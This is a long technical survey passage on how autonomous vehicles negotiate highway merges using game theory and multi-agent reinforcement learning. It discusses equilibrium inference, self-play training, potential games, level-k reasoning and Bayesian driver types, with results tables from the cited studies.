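A car can also delay choosing one equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues pass several equilibria to a second planner, which uses branch model predictive control. This method plans a tree of trajectories with a shared start and a separate branch for each way the other vehicle may behave, such as yielding or asserting itself. Only the shared start has to suit every branch, so the plan can be less cautious than one that must be safe against every possibility throughout.

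To save computing time, the tree branches only once, after the first control step of 0.1 seconds. The planner assumes that the car will know the other driver's choice from then on. This is unrealistic, but the car makes a new plan after carrying out only the first part of the old one, so it keeps hedging until its estimate becomes clear. The car can also move to a line between the two lanes to see how the other driver reacts.

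Under this approach, the other driver does not have to know any rule, but must behave roughly like one of the branches and reveal which one early enough. Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 100 four-second scenarios from recorded on-ramp merges. The surrounding vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or reacted to the vehicle ahead according to a car-following formula.

| Planner | Collisions with replayed traffic | Collisions with reactive traffic |
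|---|---|---|
| Nash, with branches | 0 | 0 |
| Nash, without branches | 0 | 0 |
| Stackelberg | 1 | 0 |
| Assumes others always yield | 1 | 0 |
| PGame | 6 | 2 |
| iLQGames | 5 | 1 |

Both Nash planners, with and without branches, avoided collisions. In one scenario, a car slowed for a second and then sped up, and every planner started to change lanes and then had to abort. The planner that assumed others would yield crashed. The smallest time-to-collision was 4.1 seconds with branches and 2.5 seconds without. None of the surrounding vehicles was calculating an equilibrium, so the tests show how the planner handles a driver who changes behavior, but not how it handles another planner that has settled on a different equilibrium.

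### Inferring which equilibrium the other car follows

In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers which equilibrium the people around it are following and then joins it. In the paper's example, three people or robots cross an open space, each heading for their own goal. This game has eight kinds of equilibrium. Six correspond to the possible orders of passing, and in the other two everyone circles the same way.

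The robot first solves the game from 50 random starting guesses, which gives it a set of candidate equilibria. Every tenth of a second, it updates each candidate and predicts where everyone should now be. Candidates whose predictions match the observed movements gain weight. The robot then follows its own strategy from the equilibrium with the most weight.

Peters and colleagues compared the method with a robot that chose an equilibrium at random and kept to it, running 100 simulations with three players and 100 with five. Inference lowered costs for both the robot and the other players. With three players, updating a candidate took just under 2 milliseconds, so the planner ran in real time once it had set up its candidates. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

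The method requires little of the other drivers, but the robot must know their goals and cost functions. Peters and colleagues also assume that the humans have agreed on an equilibrium and that the random guesses include it. The simulated humans met these conditions because the researchers generated their behaviour by solving the same game. Peters and colleagues had not yet tested the method with real people, and their scenario was not a merge.

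Le Cleac'h and colleagues recommend this method for the ALGAMES runs that stayed mismatched. It would suit those runs because each car's plan stayed fairly constant and so is easier to recognise. But only one car should switch, because if both inferred the other's equilibrium and adopted it at the same time, they would swap plans and still disagree.

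## Driving policies learned by reinforcement learning

A car that follows a learned policy does not compute an equilibrium while driving, so it cannot settle a disagreement with another car by solving the game again. Whether it plays an equilibrium, and which one, depends on its training. When a single car learns in traffic that follows fixed rules, training improves its policy through small changes that raise its reward. When several cars learn at once, each car's changes also alter the rewards that the others' policies earn.

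### Why learning may never settle

Guarantees that learners will reach an equilibrium exist mainly for games where one player's gain is the other's loss and for games where all players share one payoff. Merging is neither, since both drivers want to avoid a crash but each wants to go first. Yan and Liu (2025), in *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that no algorithm is proven to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game that mixes shared and opposing interests.

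In a small example of what can go wrong, a target-lane driver dislikes both losing a place in the queue and following closely. So this driver gets 1 for closing the gap when the merging driver tries to enter it or leaving it open when the merging driver waits, and 0 otherwise. The merging driver gets 3 for entering an open gap, −1 for trying to enter a gap that closes, and 0 for waiting.

Let x be the probability that the merging driver goes and y the probability that the target-lane driver closes the gap. The merging driver's expected payoff is 3 − 4y higher from going than from waiting, and the target-lane driver's is 2x − 1 higher from closing the gap than from leaving it open. The only equilibrium is x = 1/2, y = 3/4. Suppose each driver learns by repeatedly adjusting their own probability in the direction that raises their expected payoff. From x = y = 1/2, going is better than waiting,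 so x rises. Closing the gap then becomes better than leaving it open, so y rises too. Once y passes 3/4, waiting is better and x falls, and once x drops below 1/2, y falls as well. The probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling there, and with a fixed step size the circle slowly widens.

In the two-action merge from earlier sections, however, the same procedure ends at one of the two pure equilibria from almost any starting point, as with the replicator equations.

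### Training against copies of itself

In self-play, one policy controls several or all of the vehicles in a simulation and learns by driving among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic improves as the policy does. The method had its best-known successes in games such as Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In driving, the copies can also learn to rely on one another.

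Tang (2020), in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, used self-play to train a driving policy for a zipper merge, a short stretch of road where some vehicles need to move left and others right. The policy controlled steering, acceleration and turn signals. The reward was +100 for reaching the destination and −500 for a collision.

Training had three stages. In stage 1, the policy learned among rule-based vehicles only. In stage 2, 30% of the vehicles were rule-based, 30% used the finished stage-1 policy and 40% used the policy still in training. Stage 3 added vehicles with the stage-2 policy and cut the rule-based share to 10%. The table gives the percentage of 250 test drives in which the tested vehicle reached its destination.

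| Tested vehicle | Rule-based traffic | Half rule-based, half stage 1 | Rule-based, stages 1 and 2 | Rule-based, stages 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62.8 | – | – | – |
| Stage 1 | 94.8 | 77.2 | – | – |
| Stage 2 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Stage 3 | 93.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 98.2 |

Tang's main result is a rise from 63% to 98%, but the two figures were measured in different traffic. Among rule-based vehicles alone, the stage-3 policy did no better than the stage-1 policy.

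The results also contain a small deviation test, although Tang did not present them that way. When half the traffic uses the stage-1 policy, a vehicle using the same policy succeeds 77.2% of the time, while one that switches to the stage-3 policy succeeds 94.8% of the time. The stage-1 policy is therefore far from a best response to traffic that contains its own copies. In the traffic that includes the stage-2 policy, the stage-2 and stage-3 policies both succeed 95.2% of the time, so switching from stage 2 to stage 3 does not raise the success rate. The comparison covers only one alternative policy, and the success rate leaves out parts of the reward, so a driver might still gain by switching to something else.

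### One function that every driver climbs

The drivers in the circling example never settle because each is trying to increase a different payoff. They would settle if a single function Φ changed by exactly as much as a driver's own payoff whenever only that driver changed strategy. Game theorists call Φ a potential function, and they call a game that has one a potential game.

The two-action merge is a potential game with potential function Φ, which is 3 at go/yield and at wait/keep, 0 when both drivers give way, and −8 in a conflict. If the merging driver switches from waiting to going while the other yields, their payoff rises by 3, and so does Φ. If the target-lane driver then keeps speed instead of yielding, their payoff falls from 1 to −10, and Φ also falls by 11. The circling example has no potential function, because Φ would have to rise at every step of a full circuit and still return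 to its starting value.

When Φ is at its maximum, no driver can gain by changing only its own action, because any such gain would raise Φ further. The maximum is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium.

In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Liu extend this idea from a single decision to a whole drive. They model the merge as a Markov game, in which the vehicles' current states and actions determine everyone's rewards and the next states. A Markov potential game is one with a potential function for the drivers' total rewards. They show how to design rewards that should produce one. Each driver's reward has an own-driving term s, which depends only on that driver's speed and acceleration, and a term c for each pair of drivers, which is the same for both. With three drivers, the rewards at any moment are

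r₁ = s₁ + c₁₂ + c₁₃

r₂ = s₂ + c₁₂ + c₂₃

r₃ = s₃ + c₁₃ + c₂₃

The potential adds up every own-driving term and counts each pair's term once:

φ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃

A change in driver 1's strategy affects s₁, c₁₂ and c₁₃, which are the terms in r₁, but not s₂, s₃ or c₂₃, so φ and r₁ change by the same amount. Adding up the rewards over the drive, with later rewards counting slightly less, gives Φ for whole policies. Yan and Liu rely on an earlier theorem that gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes small steps uphill on Φ, converges to a Nash equilibrium.

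Φ differs from the drivers' total reward, which counts each pair's term twice, once for each driver. A policy trained on Φ therefore gives less weight to the danger between vehicles than one trained on the total. As a result, in the two-action merge, a shared policy proceeds with probability 3/14 when trained on Φ and 1/7 when trained on the total payoff.

### Where the assumptions fail

Yan and Liu allow drivers to give the pair terms different weights, but their potential function includes only one weight per pair. The formula therefore holds only if both drivers in a pair use the same weight. The 2025 version avoided the problem by giving every driver the same weights.

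The symmetry restriction still allows a cautious driver to give all neighbours triple weight, because dividing that driver's whole reward by three restores the symmetry and leaves the driver's preferences unchanged. Rescaling can fail when a driver gives neighbours different weights. If three vehicles all affect one another and each driver cares more about vehicles ahead than about vehicles behind, no rescaling of the three rewards makes every pair symmetric, so this construction supplies no potential function.

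The assumption about movement is a bigger problem. Yan and Liu require each car's next state to depend only on its own state and action, which is physically true because pressing the pedal in one car does not move another. But their proof also requires the other cars' trajectories to stay the same when one driver changes policy. That holds if all drivers fix their trajectories at the start, but not if they react to their neighbours, as the trained policies do.

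Suppose the merging driver changes policy and edges over earlier, which raises that driver's reward by 2. The target-lane policy reacts by braking, which lowers the target-lane driver's comfort reward by 4. Φ then changes by 2 − 4 = −2, so gradient ascent on Φ would steer the merging driver away from a change that raises that driver's own reward. The training set-up adds to the problem in two ways. Target-lane vehicles may choose only accelerations that keep the time-to-collision with their neighbours above three seconds, so one car's movement limits another's options. A simulated drive also ends when any two vehicles collide, which cuts off everyone's later rewards. The guarantee therefore covers open-loop strategies, and how far it extends to these policies depends on how strongly the vehicles react to one another.

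The theorem about gradient ascent also does not cover neural networks, let alone a single one shared by all nine vehicles. When the vehicles share a network, training levels off once the weight updates from their separate experiences cancel out, even if one driver would still gain from a change that hurts the others. Yan and Liu reduce this risk by telling the network which vehicle it is driving and whether that vehicle is on the ramp, so it can learn different behaviour for each.

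Song and Lin (2023), in *Non-zero-sum Game Control for Multi-vehicle Driving via Reinforcement Learning*, also train one network for every vehicle, in their case at intersections. They train the network to meet conditions that any Nash equilibrium must satisfy. The convergence proofs they cite require quadratic rewards and a restricted form of vehicle dynamics. Their safety penalty is not quadratic, and joint control of steering and acceleration breaks the condition on dynamics. Their evidence of convergence in that case is that training settled in their experiments.

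### The nine-vehicle forced merge

In Yan and Liu's merge of one ramp vehicle and eight target-lane vehicles, the own-driving terms penalise any departure from 15 m/s and any acceleration or braking. The pair term between the ramp vehicle and a target-lane vehicle depends on when each would reach the merging point. The penalty is about 0.22 if they are 4 and 5 seconds away, about 0.41 at 2 and 3 seconds, and about 0.05 at 4 and 6 seconds. Both vehicles receive the same penalty, so it fits the potential construction.

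They trained the network from five random seeds and tested each version on 500 scenes. For comparison, they used the same rewards to train a ramp vehicle alone among vehicles that followed a standard car-following rule. The table gives averages over the five seeds.

| Surrounding traffic | How the merging vehicle trained | Collisions in 500 scenes | Average closest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
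|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policies | Jointly | 0 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 0.50 |
| Jointly trained policies | Alone | 0 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 3.01 |
| Car-following rule | Jointly | 0 | 13.6 | 5.7 | 0.58 |
| Car-following rule | Alone | 0 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 2.98 |
| Constant speed | Jointly | 15.4 | 25.8 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| Constant speed | Alone | 15.6 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 0.67 |

A difference of 0.2 collisions in 500 scenes is no evidence for Yan and Liu's conclusion that joint training is safer. Its clear advantage is smoothness. Among jointly trained vehicles, the vehicle trained alone accelerated and braked about six times as hard as the jointly trained one, but it was much faster among the car-following vehicles it had trained with. In constant-speed traffic, both merging vehicles slowed almost to walking pace, and about 3% of the scenes still ended in a collision.

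The comparison among jointly trained vehicles is the study's closest test for a profitable deviation, because eight vehicles keep their policies while the ninth uses another one. The alternative policy kept closer to the desired speed but was much less comfortable. Which policy earned more depends on how the reward weighs speed against comfort, and Yan and Liu do not give those weights. The alternative had also been trained in different traffic, so it was unlikely to be a best response.

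They also put the policies into 100 scenes from recordings of Interstate 80 in California.

| Driver of the merging vehicle | Collisions in 100 scenes | Average closest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, as recorded | 0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 2.63 |
| Policy trained alone | 3.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.07 |
| Jointly trained policy | 0 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 0.73 |

In one scene, the human driver aimed for a small gap and had to brake sharply, while the jointly trained policy slowed earlier and took the gap behind it. This test is better evidence for joint training than the simulated scenes, because here the vehicle trained alone did crash. But recorded vehicles cannot respond to a different merging car by yielding or blocking, so the test shows how well a policy finds a gap in fixed traffic and does not cover the game between the drivers.

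Yan and Liu did not run a best-response test, so the best-response gap of their policies is unknown. Their set-up would easily allow such a test, which would involve training an exploiter against eight frozen policies.

### Training runs with different driving cultures

Even if training reaches an equilibrium, chance can determine which one. Zanardi and colleagues repeatedly trained policies for merging and intersection scenarios. Each vehicle had its own network and chose among keeping its lane, slowing down, and changing lane to the left or right. Different runs ended with different orders of passing, which the researchers call driving "cultures". Cars from runs with different cultures would be prone to the equilibrium mismatch described in the previous section, and neither could replan to resolve it.

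They also trained one central policy to control all the vehicles, and used its total cost to estimate the lowest total cost the drivers could reach. Dividing the cost of the worst separately trained run by this estimate gives an observed price of anarchy.

| Players in the merge | Stable training runs | Observed price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.27 |

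With two players, the drivers' total cost in the worst run was 41% higher than under the central policy. Zanardi and colleagues call such results efficient, and note that the observed figures underestimate the true ones, since a handful of runs may miss the worst equilibrium. The central policy may also have fallen short of the best possible outcome. The runs were treated as equilibria only because their total cost levelled off.

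They also prove an upper limit on the price of anarchy for drivers who fix their trajectories in advance. The proof divides the road into cells of space and time. Each driver has a proximity cost for the cells on and around their path, which is higher if other drivers use the same cells. If the cost of a cell rises in proportion to the number of drivers using it, the limit is 2.5. If each driver's personal cost is also at least as large as their proximity cost, the limit falls to 1.6. The trained policies react to other vehicles, so these limits do not strictly apply to them, but all the observed figures are lower.

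### H-MARL and a weaker kind of equilibrium

In *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation*, Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause (2022) consider a merge in which two vehicles learn and a third represents a human driver whose behavior the learners do not know in advance. One learner has 15 seconds to move into the other's lane. Depending on the third vehicle's speed, the learners can overtake it or merge behind it.

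Sessa and colleagues' algorithm, H-MARL, builds a statistical model of the third vehicle from past drives. Where the model is uncertain, H-MARL assumes whichever plausible behaviour would suit the learners best. The learners then try manoeuvres that depend on that behaviour, and H-MARL uses the results to correct the model. The researchers compared H-MARL with a version that uses the model's average prediction and with one that picks a plausible behaviour at random. The learners reached their goals in 80.9% of drives with H-MARL, 72.0% with the average prediction and 69.9% with random picks. These rates are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how fast the methods learn and how good the final policies are. After about 30 rounds of driving, H-MARL's policies earned about as much as policies trained with full knowledge of the third vehicle.

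H-MARL is designed to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. The vehicles draw their policies together from a shared list, and no driver can gain by committing, before the draw, to a fixed policy instead. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other arrangements. In the two-action merge, suppose the draw produces a conflict in 12% of encounters and otherwise lets either car go first with equal probability. Each driver then has an average payoff of 0.56. A driver who always gave way would get the same average, and one who always proceeded would do far worse, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its conflict rate is more than twice the 4.6% of the mixed Nash equilibrium.

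Sessa and colleagues use the last few saved versions of the learners' networks as the list, partly because independent learners may not converge to a single pair of policies. Averaging over recent versions is a reasonable way to handle circling, but the condition applies only if the cars draw the same version on the road.

They also prove a bound on how far the learners are from equilibrium during training. It applies to the dynamic regret, which is the most a driver could have gained by switching policy in each round, summed over all rounds. Under their assumptions, this sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average possible gain per round shrinks towards zero. The bound is too loose to be useful for the merge, because one of its factors is the number of learners raised to half the number of time steps. For two learners and 150 steps, that is 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². The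 experiments measured rewards and completed drives, not regret, so how far the learners were from equilibrium in the merge remains unknown.

### What "near-optimal" means on a ramp

Schester and Ortiz (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ramp controllers in self-play and found them near-optimal, meaning that they did not crash much more often than was physically unavoidable. They judged this with a reference table that marks the combinations of ramp length and starting position where the vehicles would collide even if they took the best possible evasive action.

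With three vehicles, the controller had no collisions on ramps of 60 metres or more. On a 40-metre ramp, it crashed in 20% of tests when the two nearest vehicles started level, although the reference table marks this case as avoidable. With four or more vehicles, its results were close to the reference when the gaps in traffic were at least 15 metres, but poor when they were 5 metres, about the length of the merging car.

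Matching this reference is weak evidence of an equilibrium, as any collision rate is, because a controller that always gives way could match it on a long ramp.

Schester and Ortiz's training curves also show that rewards can level off without the controller succeeding. In the fuller scene, the best controller appeared after about 4.3 million simulated merges. By about 7 million, the rewards had levelled off because the vehicles braked as hard as they could in every situation. Schester and Ortiz attribute this to the network getting stuck at a local optimum. The rewards may have contributed, since the penalty for a collision was at least 100 times the reward for a successful merge. They chose the saved version with the fewest test collisions, which avoids the collapsed controllers but tends to make the chosen one look safer than it is.

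### Self-play at large scale

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, published in 2025, applied the method at a much larger scale with Gigaflow, a simulator that generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres among different versions of itself and never trained on human driving. It outperformed earlier systems on recorded real-world scenes and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

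*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* expresses the same robustness result as a distance of more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. Together the two figures imply an average speed of around 20 km/h, which suggests city driving more than freeway merging. The study tried to build on Gigaflow's approach with a different simulator, but its policies did not match Gigaflow's performance.

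Two later projects describe limits of Gigaflow's training. *TerraZero* notes that Gigaflow's maps are synthetic and that all its vehicles have the same dynamics. According to *Pictura* (2026), Gigaflow's vehicles act on exact information from the simulator that on-board sensors could hardly provide. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the sensor problem with a simulator that renders simple images, so policies can learn directly from pixels.

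Whether a policy reaches a Nash equilibrium is a separate question from these limits. A policy that rarely crashes when driving with versions of itself has learned to coordinate with them, but a driver might still gain by pushing in more often. The policy also might not coordinate with people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward can drift away from human conventions, and adds a reward for behaviour that a model of human driving rates as likely.

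### Substitutes for a best-response gap

None of these studies reports a best-response gap, or an attainment rate based on one, for a learned merging policy. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, come closest to examining what the usual statistics miss. They argue that reward curves and success rates hide flaws, and that a policy can reach 100% success by waiting instead of negotiating.

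Han and colleagues instead give a policy a score between 0 and 1. A long tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions, estimates the value of every joint action in a situation. They turn those values into a reference distribution that gives better actions a higher probability. The score is e⁻ᴰ, where D measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference. D becomes very large if the policy almost never chooses an action that has a high probability in the reference.

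The score and the best-response gap measure different things. Han and colleagues assume that all the controlled vehicles share one reward, which removes the conflict over who goes first. The score can also rank policies in the opposite order to an equilibrium test. In the two-action merge, go/yield and wait/keep have the same total payoff, so the reference would give each about 50%. Two cars that choose go/yield 99% of the time and wait/keep otherwise would score about 0.2, although they almost always play the same equilibrium. Two cars that each toss a coin would score about 0.5, although each driver could gain 2 by always giving way.

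Policies learned from human drivers also need to be tested directly for equilibrium. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which is not about driving, proves that policies can reproduce expert behaviour exactly and still be highly exploitable. The experts' behaviour covers only the situations they reach, but an equilibrium also depends on how they would respond if somebody deviated. For example, if the recorded drivers in the target lane always hold their speed because merging drivers never force their way in, an imitator has no examples of how to respond to one who does. It might brake every time, and a merging driver could then gain by pushing in.

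## Opponents whose payoffs or reasoning are unknown

A merging vehicle often cannot determine what the driver beside it wants, or whether that driver is responding to it at all. It can still choose well by picking the action with the highest average payoff against the drivers it might be facing. Whether the two then reach an equilibrium depends largely on the other driver.

### A driver who follows a script

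Suppose a simulated target-lane vehicle keeps its speed with probability t and otherwise yields, whatever the merging vehicle does. As in the mixed-equilibrium calculation, the merging driver's average payoff is 3 − 13t from going and t from waiting, so going is better when t is below 3/14 (about 0.21) and waiting is better when t is above it.

| t | Average payoff from going | Average payoff from waiting | Merging driver's best choice | Encounters that end in an equilibrium of the table | Target-lane driver's best-response gap |
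|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | Go | 90% | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Go | 80% | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.3 | Wait | 30% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | Wait | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | −8.7 | 0.9 | Wait | 90% | 0.3 |

At t = 0.2 the merging driver goes, and the 80% of encounters in which the target-lane driver yields end in the go/yield equilibrium. At t = 0.3 the merging driver waits, and only the 30% of encounters in which the target-lane driver keeps its speed end in an equilibrium. In the rest, both drivers give way. The merging driver's choice is optimal in both cases, so its best-response gap is zero, and the target-lane driver's gap hardly changes. The attainment rate falls from 80% to 30% because the merging driver's best choice changes and the target-lane driver's script does not respond to that change.

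A target-lane driver who responds to the waiting car would keep speed every time and get a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Waiting would still be the merging driver's best choice, so every encounter would end in wait/keep. When simulated traffic follows fixed rules, a low attainment rate is therefore not evidence that the merging software chose badly.

### Games with hidden types

A driver may also be unpredictable because the merging driver does not know their payoffs. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game. Each driver has a type that determines their payoffs, and knows their own type but only the probabilities of the other's. John Harsanyi first studied such games in 1967, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017).

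In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every driver plays a best response, averaged over the types the other driver might be. Suppose only the target-lane driver's type θ is hidden. Let b(θ) be its probability and s(θ) the strategy that this type follows. The merging driver's strategy m and the strategies s(θ) form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

Σ b(θ) uₘ(m, s(θ)) ≥ Σ b(θ) uₘ(m′, s(θ)) for every alternative m′, and

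u_θ(m, s(θ)) ≥ u_θ(m, s′) for every type θ and every alternative s′,

where the sums run over all types.

Suppose some target-lane drivers are pushy. They get 2 instead of −10 if both vehicles proceed, perhaps because they count on the merging driver to brake, so keeping speed is their dominant strategy. The other drivers have the ordinary payoffs, and the merging driver cannot tell the two types apart.

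If 20% of drivers are pushy, there is an equilibrium in which the merging driver goes, ordinary drivers yield and pushy drivers keep their speed. One encounter in five then ends in a conflict, although nobody could have done better with what they knew. In another equilibrium, the merging driver waits and everyone else keeps their speed. If 30% are pushy, only this second equilibrium remains, even though 70% of drivers would have yielded. Ordinary drivers then get a payoff of 3 instead of 1 because the merging driver can't distinguish them from pushy ones.

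The outcomes at 20% match those of the script with t = 0.2. All of them would pass a test against the Bayesian game, but only 80% would pass a test against the original table.

### Drivers who reason a few steps ahead

A driver's reasoning can be unknown as well as their payoffs. In a level-k model, a level-0 driver follows a simple rule without thinking about what others will do. A level-1 driver plays the best response to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on.

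The level-0 driver in traffic models is often aggressive. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019), a level-0 vehicle assumes that all others will yield. In *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019), it treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles, which has a similar effect because a stationary car never closes a gap. A level-1 driver expects this aggression and drives cautiously, while a level-2 driver expects caution and drives aggressively.

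In the two-action merge, drivers with an even level therefore proceed and drivers with an odd level give way. An encounter ends in an equilibrium only if one level is odd and the other even. Two level-1 drivers both give way, and two level-2 drivers both proceed and conflict. If each driver is equally likely to be level 1 or level 2, half of all encounters end in an equilibrium and a quarter end in a conflict, the same as if each driver chose by tossing a coin.

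Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, note that this chain of best responses need not converge, but that if it does, the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-action merge, the chain alternates forever. It would settle immediately if the level-0 rule were instead that merging drivers go and target-lane drivers yield, because drivers at every higher level would do the same.

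Bouton and colleagues used the levels to train a vehicle in stages to change lanes past a stopped car, in traffic with gaps of around 2 metres. Policies at odd levels learn to merge, and those at even levels learn to keep their lane. Each policy trains among a random mix of drivers from all the lower levels. The lowest level consists of rule-based drivers who vary in how willingly they yield.

Each combination of policy and traffic was tested in 500 simulations. The merging policies at levels 1, 3 and 5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, and levels 3 and 5 did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, including some traffic unlike any they had trained with. All the learned policies collided in more than 2% of runs. Level 5 barely improved on level 3, which suggests that further levels would add little to the success rate, but does not show that the policies had reached an equilibrium.

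Garzón and Spalanzani (2019), in *Game theoretic decision making for autonomous vehicles' merge manoeuvre*, used level-k reasoning because they judged a Nash equilibrium unattainable with so many players and actions. They simulated a traffic jam with up to six players and a 25-metre ramp. In one example, a rule-based vehicle merged after nine seconds, while a level-2 vehicle merged after three, ahead of a driver it predicted would brake. The level-1 policy's expected rewards were mostly negative, which implies a considerable risk of collision. The level-2 policy's expected rewards were mostly positive, though some collisions remained likely.

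A level-k driver assumes its opponent is at level k − 1, and Li and colleagues warn that such a driver may do badly against anyone else. In a cognitive hierarchy model, a driver assigns a probability to each lower level and plays the best response to the mixture. *CHARMS* (2025) builds its simulated drivers this way. In the two-action merge, a merging driver who assigns probability b to a level-2 opponent and 1 − b to a level-1 opponent goes if b is below 3/14.

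### Learning the type from what the driver does

A planner can update these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it watches the driver. It multiplies each type's probability by how likely that type was to do what the driver just did, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 30% of drivers are pushy, and that in any half second a pushy driver closes the gap with probability 0.7 and an ordinary one with probability 0.2. If a driver leaves the gap open for half a second, the probability that they are pushy falls to 14%, and going becomes the better choice for the merging vehicle. If they close it, the probability rises to 60%. With a conflict penalty of 100 instead of 10, the merging vehicle should go only if the probability that the driver is pushy is below 2.9%. The gap must then stay open for three half seconds in a row, as the probability falls to 14%, 6% and then 2%.

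According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, beliefs can often identify the right type after only a few observations, provided that the types considered include it or a similar one.

Li and colleagues apply the method to a forced merge. Their automated car starts by assigning equal probability to the other driver being level-1 or level-2, and updates these probabilities every second. It plans three seconds ahead and requires a 99% probability of staying at least 8 metres from the other vehicle whenever they share a lane. It merged ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver. The paper gives one example of each merge and no success rate, and the simulated human always followed one of the two models the car was considering.

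### Acting to find out

Watching another driver reveals their type only if the types behave differently. In the equilibrium where the merging driver waits, pushy and ordinary drivers both keep their speed, so the merging driver can't tell them apart. If 30% of drivers are pushy, a merging driver who knew the type could wait for the pushy ones and go ahead of the rest, for an average payoff of 2.4 instead of 1.

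The merging vehicle can learn a driver's type by making a manoeuvre that the types react to differently. The evolutionary planner by Liu and colleagues did this when it accelerated to test a driver. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, encourage such tests by giving the planner an extra reward for reducing the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of their uncertainty. Equal belief in two types has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, so a manoeuvre that moves the belief from the first to the second adds 0.53 times a chosen weight to the reward.

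The planner models other drivers as level-1 or level-2 reasoners who are more likely to choose better actions than worse ones. Each driver's level and how reliably they choose better actions are hidden from the planner. The planner can accelerate, slow down, hold its speed, change lanes, or signal its intention by moving half a metre towards the target lane. Before each action, it simulates many possible sequences of its own and the other drivers' actions, four steps ahead.

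Dai and colleagues first tested the planner's beliefs against drivers who did follow the level-k models. With one such driver and one second of computing time, the planner gave more than half its probability to the correct level in 85% of runs. Without the information reward, it did so in 80.5%.

They then tested lane changing in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead. The other vehicles used a standard car-following rule instead of the level-k models, and in half the runs they yielded when the automated car came close. The baseline, NNMPC, predicts the other vehicles' paths with a neural network and plans around them. Each row averages 50 runs.

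| Vehicles in target lane | Planner | Time to merge (s) | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With information reward | 5.5 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | Without it | 7.0 | 6% | 4% |
| 1 | NNMPC | 20.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | With information reward | 7.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | Without it | 9.0 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | NNMPC | 24.7 | 2% | 0% |
| 6 | With information reward | 10.2 | 8% | 6% |
| 6 | Without it | 12.6 | 12% | 10% |
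| 6 | NNMPC | 31.5 | 4% | 16% |

The planner with the information reward merged about three times as fast as the cautious baseline but collided more often in all three settings. Over 150 runs it had 7 collisions, compared with 3 for the baseline. These counts are too small to show how large the difference is. For example, 4 collisions in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The baseline often stopped and waited for everyone to pass, so with six vehicles it failed more often overall, in 20% of runs compared with 14% for the planner with the information reward. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a limit on collision probability or a low-level controller that avoids collisions.

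Removing the information reward raised total collisions from 7 to 15. Dai and colleagues think this is probably because the planner estimated the drivers' levels less accurately, but these vehicles had no reasoning level to estimate. Half of them yielded when the car came close, so edging towards the lane may have helped simply by making them yield.

### Planning for several intentions

A planner can also prepare a response to each type of opponent and choose among them later. The planner described two sections ago does this by computing a tree of trajectories that branches after 0.1 seconds. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a game with an adjustable branching time.

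For a merge, the planner would compute one trajectory for each possible type of target-lane driver and minimise the trajectories' average cost, weighted by its belief in each type. All its trajectories must use the same acceleration and steering until the branching time, when it expects to have identified the driver's type. In each branch, the other driver's trajectory is that type's best response to the merging vehicle's trajectory in the same branch, so the solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

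If the branching time is immediate, each type gets its own plan, and the car has to guess which one to follow. If the planner never expects to learn the type, there is no branching, and it must find a single plan that is safe against every type. In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the road who may walk on or turn back. With no branching, the car brakes hard because both sides of the road might be blocked. With an intermediate branching time, it slows a little and keeps both routes open.

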